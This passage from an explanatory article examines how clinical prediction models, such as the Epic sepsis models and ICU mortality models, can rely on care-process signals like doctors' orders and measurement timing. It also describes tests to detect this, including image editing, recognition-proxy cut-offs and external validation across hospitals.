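The models still appeared to predict death well. They did not use the raw image. One set of 12 inputs combined a radiologist's findings, two measurements from the film, age, sex and blood group. The best model using all 12 had an AUC of 0.95 on 100 test patients. The best models using different selections of four inputs had AUCs from 0.88 to 0.98, while the best model using a set of 74 inputs reached only about 0.77.

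These figures are probably too optimistic. The best 12-input model was right for 76% of patients in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, but for 88% of the test patients. The four-input model with an AUC of 0.96 rose from 70% to 82%. Accuracy usually stays about the same or falls on new patients, so the 100 test patients may have been unusually easy to classify. Age was also an input, so the results don't reflect the film alone.

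The restriction left other care-process signals in place. Gok and colleagues list breathing support, treatment, the patient's position and the geometry of the film among the factors that could have influenced their results. They also computed image features from the whole film, including any visible tubes and wires.

The Cobb angle, a measure of how much the spine curves, may carry a care-process signal even when the same machine is used for everyone. All six of the researchers' methods for ranking the 74 inputs selected it. A curved spine may indicate frailty, which is part of the patient state. But Gok and colleagues caution that the angle may partly reflect how the patient was lying. A nurse may find it harder to straighten a patient who is heavily sedated or attached to several machines.

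Restriction can cause over-matching too. Everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, so testing a model only on those patients gives little evidence of how well it tells very sick people from healthy ones. The results also apply only to the patients who remain. If researchers restrict a test to healthier people, such as participants in a screening trial, they learn little about how the model performs on a ward.

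A restricted test does not show whether a model trained on mixed films has learned to use technique. If the model raises the predicted risk whenever it detects a bedside film, it will do so for every patient in an all-bedside test, which may leave their ranking unchanged. Its reliance on technique would matter again once a hospital used the model on both kinds of film.

### Editing the care process out of an image

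Editing a film avoids the need to find similar patients. Researchers alter one feature and compare the model's predictions for the original and the edited copy. Both show the same patient, so the severity of illness should be the same. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand, swapping side markers between films. Newer methods use image generators, which can make larger changes.

Xing and colleagues built a generator that redraws PA films as AP films and vice versa. To test whether it could expose a shortcut, they created ten training sets with an increasingly strong artificial link between view and effusion. In the most extreme set, 81.0% of PA films showed an effusion, compared with 0.6% of AP films, the reverse of the usual pattern. They trained a network on each set to detect effusions, switched the view of every test film, and counted how many predictions changed.

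The share of predictions that changed rose from 11% without the artificial link to 47% with the strongest link. The networks' AUC on real films stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so none would have looked obviously broken in an ordinary test. As a control, the researchers made changes that preserved the view, such as mirroring the film or shifting its colours slightly. Their effect did not grow with the strength of the link, which suggests that the networks were responding to the view rather than to any alteration.

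The edits were imperfect. According to a separate classifier, the view changed in 99.6% of films, but the effusion status stayed the same in only 72.6%. Some of the apparent changes in effusion status are the classifier's own errors. But if an edit accidentally adds or removes fluid, even a network that doesn't use the view should change its prediction. This could account for some of the changed predictions in the set without an artificial link.

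Devices are harder to edit than views. When Xing and colleagues added or removed devices on films from a Brazilian hospital, a classifier classed 72.9% of the edits as successful. The classifier was unreliable on PA films (AUC 0.743), so the true success rate is uncertain.

Li, Girten and colleagues (2026), in *PCXR-Copilot*, removed devices from 1,000 films of children in cardiac intensive care. The films were difficult, with a median of 19 devices or parts of devices on each. One network outlined the devices, and another filled the outlined areas with plausible tissue. This reduced the difference in brightness between those areas and the surrounding tissue by 67%. Traces of devices remained in some films, particularly where the first network had missed part of a thin wire or where several devices overlapped.

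When the researchers then recalculated an index of fluid in the lungs, its correlation with the share of the lung covered by devices fell from 0.126 to 0.049. This suggests that the original index counted some bright devices as fluid, though the correlation was weak to begin with. Even a perfect edit might not reduce the correlation to zero, because sicker children may have both more devices and more fluid.

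Li and colleagues could not check the edited films against real ones, because hospitals do not take a second, identical film with the devices removed. *PRISM* (2025), which removes devices in response to a written description without anyone outlining them, has the same limitation. *RoentMod* takes a related approach, adding a chosen finding to a real chest film while leaving the care process unchanged. If a network has learned to recognise collapsed lungs by their drains, adding a collapsed lung without a drain should have little effect on its prediction.

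### Checking the edits

An edited image can contain traces of the editing, and a model may respond to those instead of the intended change. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) controls for this in models that answer questions about X-rays, scans and colonoscopy pictures. The researchers made two copies of each of 219 images with a lesion. In one they erased the lesion, and in the other they left it intact and filled in an area of the same shape elsewhere. A model that relies on the lesion should change its answer only for the first copy, while a model that merely detects editing would change its answer for both.

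Nine commercial models answered correctly on 83% to 89% of the original images. After the lesion was edited out, they still reported it on 41% to 62% of the images. They reported no lesions on the blank images, so they were not just answering yes to every question. They may have relied on the surrounding anatomy, or on parts of the lesion that the edit missed.

To check for incomplete edits, the researchers asked medical specialists to examine a sample without knowing which images were edited. The specialists accepted only 20 of 36 erasures. On those 20, the models still reported the erased finding 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%), so incomplete erasure does not explain most of the errors. Without this check, however, the researchers would have counted many failed edits as valid tests.

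Success on edited images may not carry over to real ones. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images with erased lesions, and it then reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions in the test as still present. But it did no better than the original model on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy images, each showing the same patient with and without a polyp. The training apparently taught it something specific to edited images.

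All these experiments test models that detect findings or lesions, not models that predict death. Researchers could run a comparable test on an outcome-anchored model by erasing the breathing tube from intensive-care films, making a control edit of the same shape elsewhere, and comparing the changes in predicted risk. Radiologists would need to confirm that the tube was gone and the lungs unchanged. Even then, the edited films would show patients with failing lungs and no breathing tube. Such films are uncommon in intensive care, so the model might handle them poorly for reasons unrelated to the tube.

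## Testing predictions made before clinicians act

Hospital records are timestamped, so researchers can also score only the predictions a model made before clinicians seem to have recognized the illness. They mark that moment with a proxy, such as the first blood-culture order, and discard every later prediction. If the model was mostly responding to doctors' orders, its AUC should fall, because those orders did not yet exist when it made the remaining predictions.

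The timeline below follows an imaginary patient with sepsis. The model raises an alert when its risk score reaches 6.

| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Staff admit the patient | 2 |
| 10:00 | A nurse records a slightly raised temperature | 3 |
| 11:30 | A doctor orders a blood culture and a lactate test | 3 |
| 12:00 | The patient receives antibiotics, and the model raises an alert | 7 |
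| 15:00 | The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis | 12 |

The alert came three hours before the recorded onset of sepsis, so a conventional evaluation counts it as an early warning. But it came half an hour after the doctor's first order, placed at 11:30. A test that uses this order as the proxy keeps only the scores from before then. The highest of these is 3, which is too low to trigger an alert, so the test doesn't credit the model with one.

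Doctors often act well before a patient meets the formal criteria. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time set by Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and failing organs.

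### The original Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a sepsis model that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model was a logistic regression that regularly updated each patient's score from 0 to 100. Its inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often give because they already suspect sepsis.

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes.

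Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, note that in this validation the model's scores often crossed the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate. They measured how accurate the model's predictions were before doctors acted, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. As a proxy for when doctors acted, they used the earliest order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. They gave each hospitalisation the highest score the model produced before a cut-off, and compared three cut-offs.

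| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last cut-off, about 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so an alert was no better than picking patients at random. In 84.8% of sepsis cases, at least one of the orders came before the patient met the criteria. Many predictions that a conventional evaluation would count as early therefore came after doctors had begun to act.

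The AUC depended on the proxy, at 0.61 for predictions made before fluids and 0.53 for those made before a blood culture. Only 29% of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, typically around the time they met the sepsis criteria, so the fluids cut-off removed few predictions. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis.

The model's use of orders does not explain the whole fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because earlier predictions also rest on less data. Records held a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for the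 Epic model. More than half of the Epic model's fall might therefore have occurred even if it had not used orders.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments. Even when sepsis onset was defined by the formal criteria, the median alert came 0 minutes before it, so at least half of the alerts gave no advance warning.

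### The updated model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. Their proxy was the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test, or a culture of blood or another body fluid.

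| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before first order | Median warning before first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. The warning times cover only patients the model correctly flagged, at a threshold chosen to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that threshold, 74% to 87% of flagged patients never developed sepsis.

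This is much better evidence of early prediction than Kamran and colleagues found for the first version, but the model was not the only thing that changed. Wong and colleagues also ran the first version on their patients, and its AUC before sepsis criteria ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The same model had scored 0.63 in the 2021 validation, so the choice of hospitals, patients and sepsis definition can make a large difference. The two tests of predictions made before treatment differed in several ways:

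- Kamran and colleagues studied inpatients, while the newer study included people who visited only the emergency department. At MetroHealth the median visit lasted about five hours. Many of these patients were probably not very ill, which makes them easy to rank below patients with sepsis.
- Kamran and colleagues combined two definitions from US government agencies, while the newer study used Sepsis-3.
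- Fluids counted as a sign of recognition only in the earlier study. In the newer one, if no order came before the patient met the criteria, the researchers used the time of the criteria as the cut-off.
- The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. The newer study therefore excluded patients who met the criteria in that hour without a count, who made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

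In both studies, the model being tested could alert staff, which may have affected when they ordered tests. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by running the second version without showing clinicians its scores. Its AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89 in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital system, and did not fall when the researchers discarded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics.

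However, this test could hardly have shown a drop in performance, because the researchers dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the patient's cultures or antibiotics, so the proxy and the onset nearly coincided. Lactate orders were not part of the onset definition, and when the researchers kept only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell to 0.75. That result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinical recognition.

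The lactate result doesn't clearly count against the model either. The AUC fell, but the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.24 to 0.38. That area tends to rise when the outcome is more common, so the patients left in the test probably had a higher rate of sepsis. They may also have been more alike, which would make them harder to rank.

### How the choice of scores affects AUC

A patient may have hundreds of predictions during a stay, so researchers have to decide which to score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared two methods on 31,951 hospitalisations. They ran the second version of the sepsis model silently and without local tuning.

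The first method used one score per patient, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for the others. The AUC was 0.86. In the second method, the researchers took recent scores at each hour of the stay, checked who developed sepsis in the next eight hours, and averaged the hourly results. The AUC was 0.62.

Tuttle and colleagues explain that patients without sepsis had short stays, with a median of 4.7 hours, so the model had few chances to give them a high score by mistake. The second method also compares patients at the same hour of their stay, so giving everyone higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis cases began, does not improve a model's results.

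In Kamran and colleagues' data, the imbalance probably ran the other way. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, long enough for about 260 scores, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, or about 15 scores. The highest of 260 scores will tend to exceed the highest of 15 even if the scores are random, so the AUC of 0.62 may be too low. Cutting off the sepsis patients' records even earlier could make the imbalance worse and might help explain an AUC below 0.5. A fair test needs comparable periods for patients with and without the outcome.

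### Choosing a recognition proxy

Yang and colleagues use the two Epic models to argue that developers must test each model at the stage of care where they want doctors to use it. Their framework identifies four sources of concern and a remedy for each.

| Concern | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Discharge codes used for an earlier prediction | Use the record as it stood at the time of prediction |
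| Clinical judgement in the inputs | An unplanned lactate test | Trace where inputs came from, and test predictions made before a recognition proxy |
| Clinical judgement in the outcome | The first antibiotic dose used to date an infection | Explain how staff confirm and date the outcome |
| Treatment that changes the outcome | Deaths after early antibiotics | Describe the result as a prediction under existing care, and study treatment effects separately |

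Four kinds of records can serve as proxies for when clinicians first recognized a problem. Notes that mention a suspicion may be closest to that moment, but doctors write them inconsistently and sometimes late. Diagnostic orders have clearer times, but some are routine screening. Treatments usually come later, once a doctor has made a decision. Formal diagnoses can come days after the first concern. For example, the standard definition of a pancreatic fistula, a leak after pancreatic surgery, depends on a fixed day after the operation.

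A later proxy usually makes the test easier because it excludes fewer of the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues therefore want researchers to choose the proxy in advance, state how they will handle patients without one, and repeat the analysis with plausible alternatives.

Developers should answer two questions before deploying a model. The first is whether the information behind its accuracy is available when doctors most need help. A model that depends on lactate results, for instance, may fail this test if doctors order lactate only after they suspect sepsis. The second is whether validation supports the model's accuracy when the availability of that information changes, as it may at a hospital that orders lactate later. Checking for leakage answers neither question, and a high overall AUC or good results at another hospital may not either.

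### What the cut-off changes

Discarding predictions can remove some patients from the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and doctors order a blood culture for 20 of them on arrival, before the model has produced a score. Without those 20, the sepsis rate falls from 5% to about 3%. They were probably the most visibly ill. If the model ranks them above patients without sepsis 95% of the time, and does so 70% of the time for the other 30, removing those 20 lowers its AUC from 0.80 to 0.70, even if the model never used an order.

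For this reason, Yang and colleagues warn against treating the fall in AUC as the share of accuracy that came from clinical judgement. The AUC for predictions made before the proxy is still useful because it measures how well the model ranks patients for whom an early warning is possible.

Data from before the cut-off may also reflect clinical judgement. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure every half hour before a doctor orders anything, and the model can use those extra readings. A high AUC therefore shows that the model can predict sepsis before the chosen order, but not necessarily before anyone was worried.

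The proxy can also come too early, which makes the test too strict. If a hospital tests everyone's lactate on arrival, using the first lactate order as the cut-off would discard nearly every prediction, including those made long before anyone suspected sepsis.

### Claims that a model recognised illness first

Predicting that a patient will develop sepsis tomorrow is different from recognising that the patient is already getting worse. Yang and colleagues argue that a claim to recognise deterioration needs independent evidence of when it became recognisable. They suggest that reviewers examine the record as it stood at successive times, without seeing later events or the model's scores.

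For instance, reviewers might find no clear deterioration in a surgical patient's record at noon, but enough evidence of it at 6 pm. The change became recognisable at some point between those times. If the first relevant order came at 10 pm, the meaning of an alert depends on its time:

- An alert at 10 am is a prediction of a future change, because the evidence for a current one was not yet sufficient.
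- An alert at 3 pm is ambiguous, because the change may or may not have been recognisable by then.
- An alert at 8 pm supports the claim that the model recognised the change two hours before the order.

The reviewers must also assess patients who recovered without complications. Otherwise, they could learn to expect complications in every record, and the researchers could not count false alarms. The reviewers' judgements serve as the standard for testing how accurately the model detects deterioration. The reviews would take a lot of expert time, although Yang and colleagues allow validated rules to replace some of them. Their paper proposes the method but does not apply it to patient data.

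### Late events in predictions of death

Data from the end of the stay are a particular problem for models that predict death in hospital. Doctors may withdraw treatment or order comfort care because they expect the patient to die, and a model that receives records of these decisions can predict death almost perfectly.

Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, measured the effect in two intensive-care databases. They trained simple classifiers on three summaries of each patient's record: a neural network's internal representation, a sparse version of it in which only a few features are active at once, and a count of recorded events. The table gives the AUC for predicting death from the first 48 hours and from the full stay.

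| Summary of the record | MIMIC-IV, 48 hours | MIMIC-IV, full stay | eICU, 48 hours | eICU, full stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal representation | 0.914 | 0.975 | 0.880 | 0.967 |
| Sparse features | 0.836 | 0.997 | 0.871 | 0.998 |
| Event counts | 0.864 | 0.945 | 0.827 | 0.855 |

Including late events changed the ranking of the methods as well as their scores. With data from the full stay, the sparse features scored best in both databases, with a nearly perfect AUC. With 48 hours of data, they did worse than the internal representation in both databases, and worse than simple event counts in MIMIC-IV. A developer who compared the methods only on full stays would have chosen the wrong one for early prediction.

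Some of the gain from using data from the full stay is legitimate, because a patient's condition on day six predicts survival better than their condition on day two. The comparison does not separate this gain from the effect of end-of-life care.

A 48-hour limit is also weaker than a recognition proxy, because it falls at the same time for every patient. Someone who dies after 40 hours may have a comfort-care order within the window, and most intensive-care patients were admitted because doctors already knew they were seriously ill. A stricter test could discard predictions made after the first order to limit treatment, to show whether the model predicts death before doctors record that they expect it.

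### Follow-up that ends on a fixed date

Predictions of death over several years have a different timing problem. When follow-up ends on a fixed date, patients with recent records can count as deaths but not as long-term survivors. A model can therefore score well by assigning high risk to recent records, as in the mammogram study by Xu and colleagues.

They also simulated the problem with 10,000 records from 2018 to 2025 and follow-up that ended in 2026. Everyone had the same underlying risk, so a model should have had an AUC above 0.5 only by chance. But the inputs contained clues to each record's date, and 57% of the records were less than five years old when follow-up ended. A survival model reached an AUC of 0.73 for five-year prediction.

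The C-index, which compares patients by when their outcomes occurred, stayed near 0.5 in this simulation. In a second version, recent patients without the outcome also had shorter documented follow-up. The C-index rose to 0.61 in that version, and the AUC was 0.81. Follow-up can be shorter for these patients in practice because hospitals may record a death whenever it occurs, but often learn that a patient is still well only at the next visit.

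Statistical reweighting, a common correction for incomplete follow-up, barely helped. It lowered the AUC only from 0.73 to 0.70 in the first simulation, because it cannot supply the missing five-year survivors. Extending follow-up to five years for everyone brought the AUC to about 0.5 in both simulations. Removing recent records also worked in the first simulation, but left an AUC of 0.63 in the second, where documented follow-up still differed by date.

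Developers can check for the problem by using the record's date alone as a risk score. Xu and colleagues also suggest comparing pairs of patients with the same outcome and similar follow-up. A model that ignores dates should give the more recent patient the higher risk about half the time. In the mammogram study, this happened in 58% of pairs for five-year predictions with the original follow-up, and in 49% after the researchers extended the follow-up and retrained the model. A share above half is only a warning sign, because the true risk may also have risen over the years.

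## Testing at hospitals that measure patients differently

Hospitals differ in how often staff check patients and in what prompts a doctor to order a test, and researchers can use these differences to test what a model has learned. A dangerously low blood pressure should mean much the same everywhere, whereas ordering habits are partly local. A model that relies on physiology should therefore keep most of its accuracy at a new hospital, but one that relies on local habits should lose much of it.

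Suppose the routine blood round at one hospital is at 6 am, and doctors order tests at 4 am only when they are worried. 60% of patients who die have had a 4 am test, compared with 10% of survivors, so a model that uses only whether a patient had a 4 am test has an AUC of 0.75. At a second hospital, the routine round starts at 4 am, and 80% of patients have a test at that hour whether or not they survive. The same model has an AUC of 0.5 there and rates most patients as high risk.

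Testing a model at a new hospital is known as external validation. Developers usually report the result as a single score, which cannot show which part of the model failed. A more informative test has three steps.

1. At the first hospital, train a series of models, each with all the inputs of the previous one plus one new kind.
2. Test the models unchanged at the new hospital, and compare each with the previous one on the same patients.
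3. Train the same series on data from the new hospital.

Comparing models on the same patients matters because the new hospital's patients may be harder for every model to rank. The last step helps explain a gain that disappears at the new hospital. If the new inputs help a model trained locally, they carry information at both hospitals but mean different things. If they don't help that model either, they probably add little there.

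### Deaths at one hospital and 204 others

In October 2026, Pike ran this test on adults who had been in intensive care for at least 48 hours. The models used measurements from those 48 hours to predict death in hospital. The training data came from 7,762 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One test set had 21,682 patients treated later at the same hospital, and the other had 43,878 patients at 204 hospitals in the eICU database. Between 12% and 14% of the patients in each group died.

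The first of the three main models had about 40 inputs, mostly the latest value of each measurement. The second had about 325 and added trajectories, which summarise each measurement's severity, variability and rate of change. The third had about 500 and added observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took the measurements. A larger model with about 900 inputs brought little further benefit.

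| Inputs | Boston, log loss | Boston, AUC | Other hospitals, log loss | Other hospitals, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.298 | 0.849 | 0.309 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trajectories | 0.284 | 0.870 | 0.294 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trajectories and observation patterns | 0.279 | 0.876 | 0.295 | 0.818 |

For scale, predicting the average death rate for every patient would produce a log loss of about 0.40 in Boston and 0.37 at the other hospitals.

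Trajectories lowered log loss by about the same amount in Boston (0.01355) and at the new hospitals (0.01446, 95% confidence interval 0.01202 to 0.01701). They helped at 76% of the new hospitals, and at 91% of the 79 that had at least 100 patients, 20 deaths and 20 survivors. When Pike retrained the models on 30 resampled versions of the Boston data, trajectories helped at the new hospitals every time.

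Observation patterns lowered log loss by 0.00564 in Boston, about 40% as much as trajectories had. At the other hospitals they raised it by 0.00106 (confidence interval −0.00087 to 0.00355), so they gave no clear gain. They helped in only 11 of the 30 retrained versions.

These figures give every patient equal weight, so large hospitals count for more. When Pike gave every hospital equal weight, observation patterns made the forecasts worse by 0.00341 (0.00039 to 0.00644). They improved forecasts in 57% of the 79 larger hospitals but only 48% of all 204. Patterns learned at a big Boston hospital may fit other big hospitals better than small ones, although results from small hospitals are noisier.

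Trajectories also helped at the new hospitals with three other methods based on decision trees. But logistic regression got worse as Pike added inputs, perhaps because it handles hundreds of overlapping variables less well.

Trajectories are not purely physiological, because a trend needs at least two measurements and the worst reading depends partly on how many readings staff took. The second model could therefore also have picked up some of the nurses' and doctors' concern. The comparison shows that information about timing and frequency transferred badly from Boston once a model had the trajectories, but it does not rule out care-process signals in the trajectories themselves.

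### Training on many hospitals

Pike then trained models on the eICU patients to find out whether observation patterns lacked predictive value outside Boston or had merely failed to transfer. The table shows the change in log loss when the models received observation patterns as well as trajectories. Negative numbers mean better forecasts.

| Training patients | Test patients | Change in log loss |
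|---|---|---|
| Boston (7,762) | Boston, later years | −0.00564 |
| Boston (7,762) | eICU hospitals | +0.00106 |
| eICU hospitals | Other eICU hospitals | −0.00402 |
| eICU hospitals | Boston, earlier years | −0.00541 |
| eICU hospitals | Boston, later years | −0.00381 |
| eICU hospitals (7,762) | Boston, earlier years | −0.00844 |
| eICU hospitals (7,762) | Boston, later years | −0.00202 |

Observation patterns therefore predict death elsewhere, and models trained on many hospitals can use them at hospitals outside the training data. The number of training patients does not explain the difference between the Boston and eICU results. Observation patterns still helped in Boston when Pike trained on only 7,762 eICU patients, and they gave no clear benefit at the eICU hospitals even when Pike nearly quadrupled the training data by adding the later Boston patients.

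Pike suggests that variety in measurement practice matters more than the number of patients. If some hospitals check heart rate every hour and others every four hours, a model trained on all of them is less likely to treat an hourly check as a sign of danger in itself, because it has to find patterns that predict death under both routines. However, the eICU patients also differ from the Boston patients in other ways, so variety alone may not explain the result. Pike added the reverse test after the main analysis and ran it on only one hospital, the one in Boston.

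All the Boston patients were in the same hospital, so a model cannot rank them better by recognising the hospital, as Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks could in pooled data. The gain in Boston probably comes from differences between individual patients or between intensive care units. It may arise because nurses and doctors in many hospitals respond to a worrying patient in similar ways, for example by repeating tests sooner.

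A model trained at many hospitals can transfer well to a new one and still rely on care-process signals. So a test at a new hospital is most likely to expose this reliance in a model trained at only one hospital.

### Removing and re-timing measurements

Moving a model to another hospital changes the patients, staff and equipment at once. To change only the measurements, Pike deleted some of them from each patient's record and recalculated the model's inputs. The patient and the outcome stayed the same, much as they do when researchers edit a side marker on an X-ray.

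In one set of experiments, Pike applied the Boston models to eICU patients, keeping only about a quarter of each patient's measurements. Keeping measurements spread across the 48 hours, rather than the same number chosen at random, lowered log loss by 0.007 for the model with latest values and trajectories, and by 0.043 for the model that also had observation patterns. This second reduction is more than seven times the benefit that observation patterns had brought in Boston.

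Pike deleted the final 12 hours of measurements and, for comparison, an equal number of measurements at random. Deleting the final 12 hours raised log loss more than random deletion did, by 0.007 for the trajectory model and 0.032 for the model with observation patterns. A monitor that stops sending readings to the record for half a day could therefore do much more damage to a model that uses measurement times.

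Deleting different measurements also removes different physiological information, so the forecasts should change somewhat even in a model that ignores timing. The trajectory model is a rough control for this because it lost the same measurements. Its performance fell less, which suggests that most of the other model's decline came from the altered pattern of measurement.

In other experiments, Pike took models trained on eICU hospitals with complete records and tested them on eICU hospitals with incomplete ones. The table shows the change in log loss from adding observation patterns, before and after two attempts at repair.

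| Test records | No repair | Recalibrated | Retrained on similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −0.00402 | – | – |
| Half of measurements | −0.00067 | −0.00228 | −0.00375 |
| A quarter of measurements | +0.00497 | −0.00021 | −0.00413 |
| Final 12 hours missing | +0.01795 | +0.00778 | – |

Without retraining, the advantage from observation patterns nearly disappeared when half the measurements were missing. When only a quarter remained, the patterns made the forecasts worse. Retraining on similarly incomplete records restored the whole advantage, which means the patterns were still informative but the original model had used them incorrectly.

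This is probably because random deletion leaves the differences between patients largely intact. If one patient had 40 heart-rate readings and another had 20, they will have about 10 and 5 after Pike deletes three-quarters of the readings, so the first patient still has twice as many. A model trained on complete records may treat both as barely monitored, but a model trained on incomplete records can learn that 10 readings is a lot.

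Recalibration is a repair that takes less work. It adjusts all of a model's forecasts using a formula with two settings, one that shifts them up or down and one that makes them more or less extreme. This normally leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Recalibration recovered more than half of the original advantage when half the measurements remained, but almost none when a quarter remained. When the final 12 hours were missing, observation patterns made the forecasts worse even after recalibration.

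The model that Pike retrained on a quarter of the measurements did worse than the original on complete records, with a log loss 0.018 higher. A hospital that changes its monitoring would therefore need a new version of the model and would have to switch to it at the right time.

Pike also blended the forecasts of the Boston models with and without observation patterns, using 10,909 other eICU patients to choose the weights. The model with observation patterns received a weight of 0.50 on complete records, 0.26 with half the measurements, and 0.09 with a quarter. With a quarter of the measurements, the blend therefore depended almost entirely on the model without observation patterns.

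Real changes in monitoring are seldom random. A short-staffed ward might skip checks on stable patients and keep checking the ones who worry the nurses, which could make the number of readings more informative. The experiments show that a model depends on measurement timing, but not how much accuracy it would lose after a particular change of policy. They are still useful because a developer can run them on data from a single hospital before anyone uses the model elsewhere.

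### Sepsis deaths and kidney injury

Pike cites two other studies from 2026 that raise similar doubts about observation patterns. Yamamoto, Tohyama and colleagues tested models that predict death from sepsis across the MIMIC-IV and eICU databases and found that adding features of the observation process made the models transfer less well. Zou, Huang and colleagues studied acute kidney injury in intensive care and found that such features added little beyond trajectories.

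The kidney result matches the July 2026 preprint on orders and values, in which adding test orders to a model that already had the measured values raised its AUC by only 0.006. But a small gain in AUC is a different finding from a failure to transfer to other hospitals, since observation patterns can add little even when staff everywhere behave the same way.

The sepsis study is less independent of Pike's than it appears, because both used data from MIMIC and eICU. The review *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) found that 36 of 84 studies used a version of MIMIC as their main data source, and warned that this concentration may amplify clinical practices peculiar to those data. Dozens of published models may therefore have learned the habits of the same doctors and nurses in Boston. Only four of the 84 studies collected their data prospectively, under a plan made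 before the outcomes occurred.

### Care-process signals that transfer

A model can remain just as accurate at a new hospital and still rely on the care process. At any hospital, a doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night, outside the routine round, is probably worried about the patient. Doctors attend similar medical schools and follow the same national guidelines, and many hospitals use the same records software, which makes ordering habits more alike and helps care-process signals transfer.

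The asthma rule would probably also have transferred to other hospitals that treated asthmatics the same way. Testing the model at ten such hospitals would have made the rule look more trustworthy with each test without making it safer to act on.

Good results at several hospitals suggest that the model will work at the next one too. They are weaker evidence that it detects something doctors have missed, since it may be relying on signs of doctors' worry that are similar across hospitals.

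To make the results easier to interpret, the developer can train a process-only baseline at the first hospital and test it at the new one alongside the full model. If the baseline's AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.60 while the full model's stays at 0.90, the recorded habits the baseline uses cannot explain most of the full model's accuracy at the new hospital. If both AUCs hold steady, the developer learns little about which information the full model uses. The second result is plausible because Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' single model of billing charges reached an AUC of 0.89 across 973 hospitals.

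### Models of physiology that fail to transfer

A model that relies on physiology can also do worse at a new hospital. In Pike's study, the AUC of the simplest Boston model, which used mainly the latest values, was 0.058 lower at the eICU hospitals than in Boston, about ten times the 0.005 that observation patterns had added in Boston. The model without observation patterns lost as much as the model with them, so the fall in AUC alone does not show that a model relied on local ordering habits.

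A model may perform worse at a new hospital because the mix of patients is different. If the new hospital admits only patients who are about equally ill, any model will rank them less accurately, even if each measurement means what it did before. Treatment can also change what a measurement means. A normal blood pressure is less reassuring in a patient who needs drugs to maintain it, so a model without data on those drugs may estimate the risk incorrectly at a hospital that uses them more.

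Differences in how hospitals record measurements can also make a model less accurate at a new hospital. *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock* (2026) trained a neural network on each of two databases, MIMIC-III from Boston and one from Amsterdam, and tested it on the other. The Dutch database groups patients' ages and weights into bands to protect their privacy, whereas MIMIC-III mostly gives exact values. The network trained in Boston lost accuracy in Amsterdam, while the one trained in Amsterdam transferred better to Boston. The researchers think the bands are a likely reason.

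If so, part of the failure came from how age was recorded, not from how doctors and nurses treated patients. A network that has learned how risk rises between the ages of 61 and 69 cannot apply that pattern if the new database puts everyone in their sixties in one band. The bands also make the patients at the two hospitals look more different than they are.

Researchers have to match the variables in the two databases before running the test, and mistakes in matching can make physiology appear not to transfer. Pike could not find a comparable definition of a period on a ventilator in eICU, so the models for that transfer had no ventilation inputs. Pike also left out the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of how conscious a patient is, because the databases recorded it differently.

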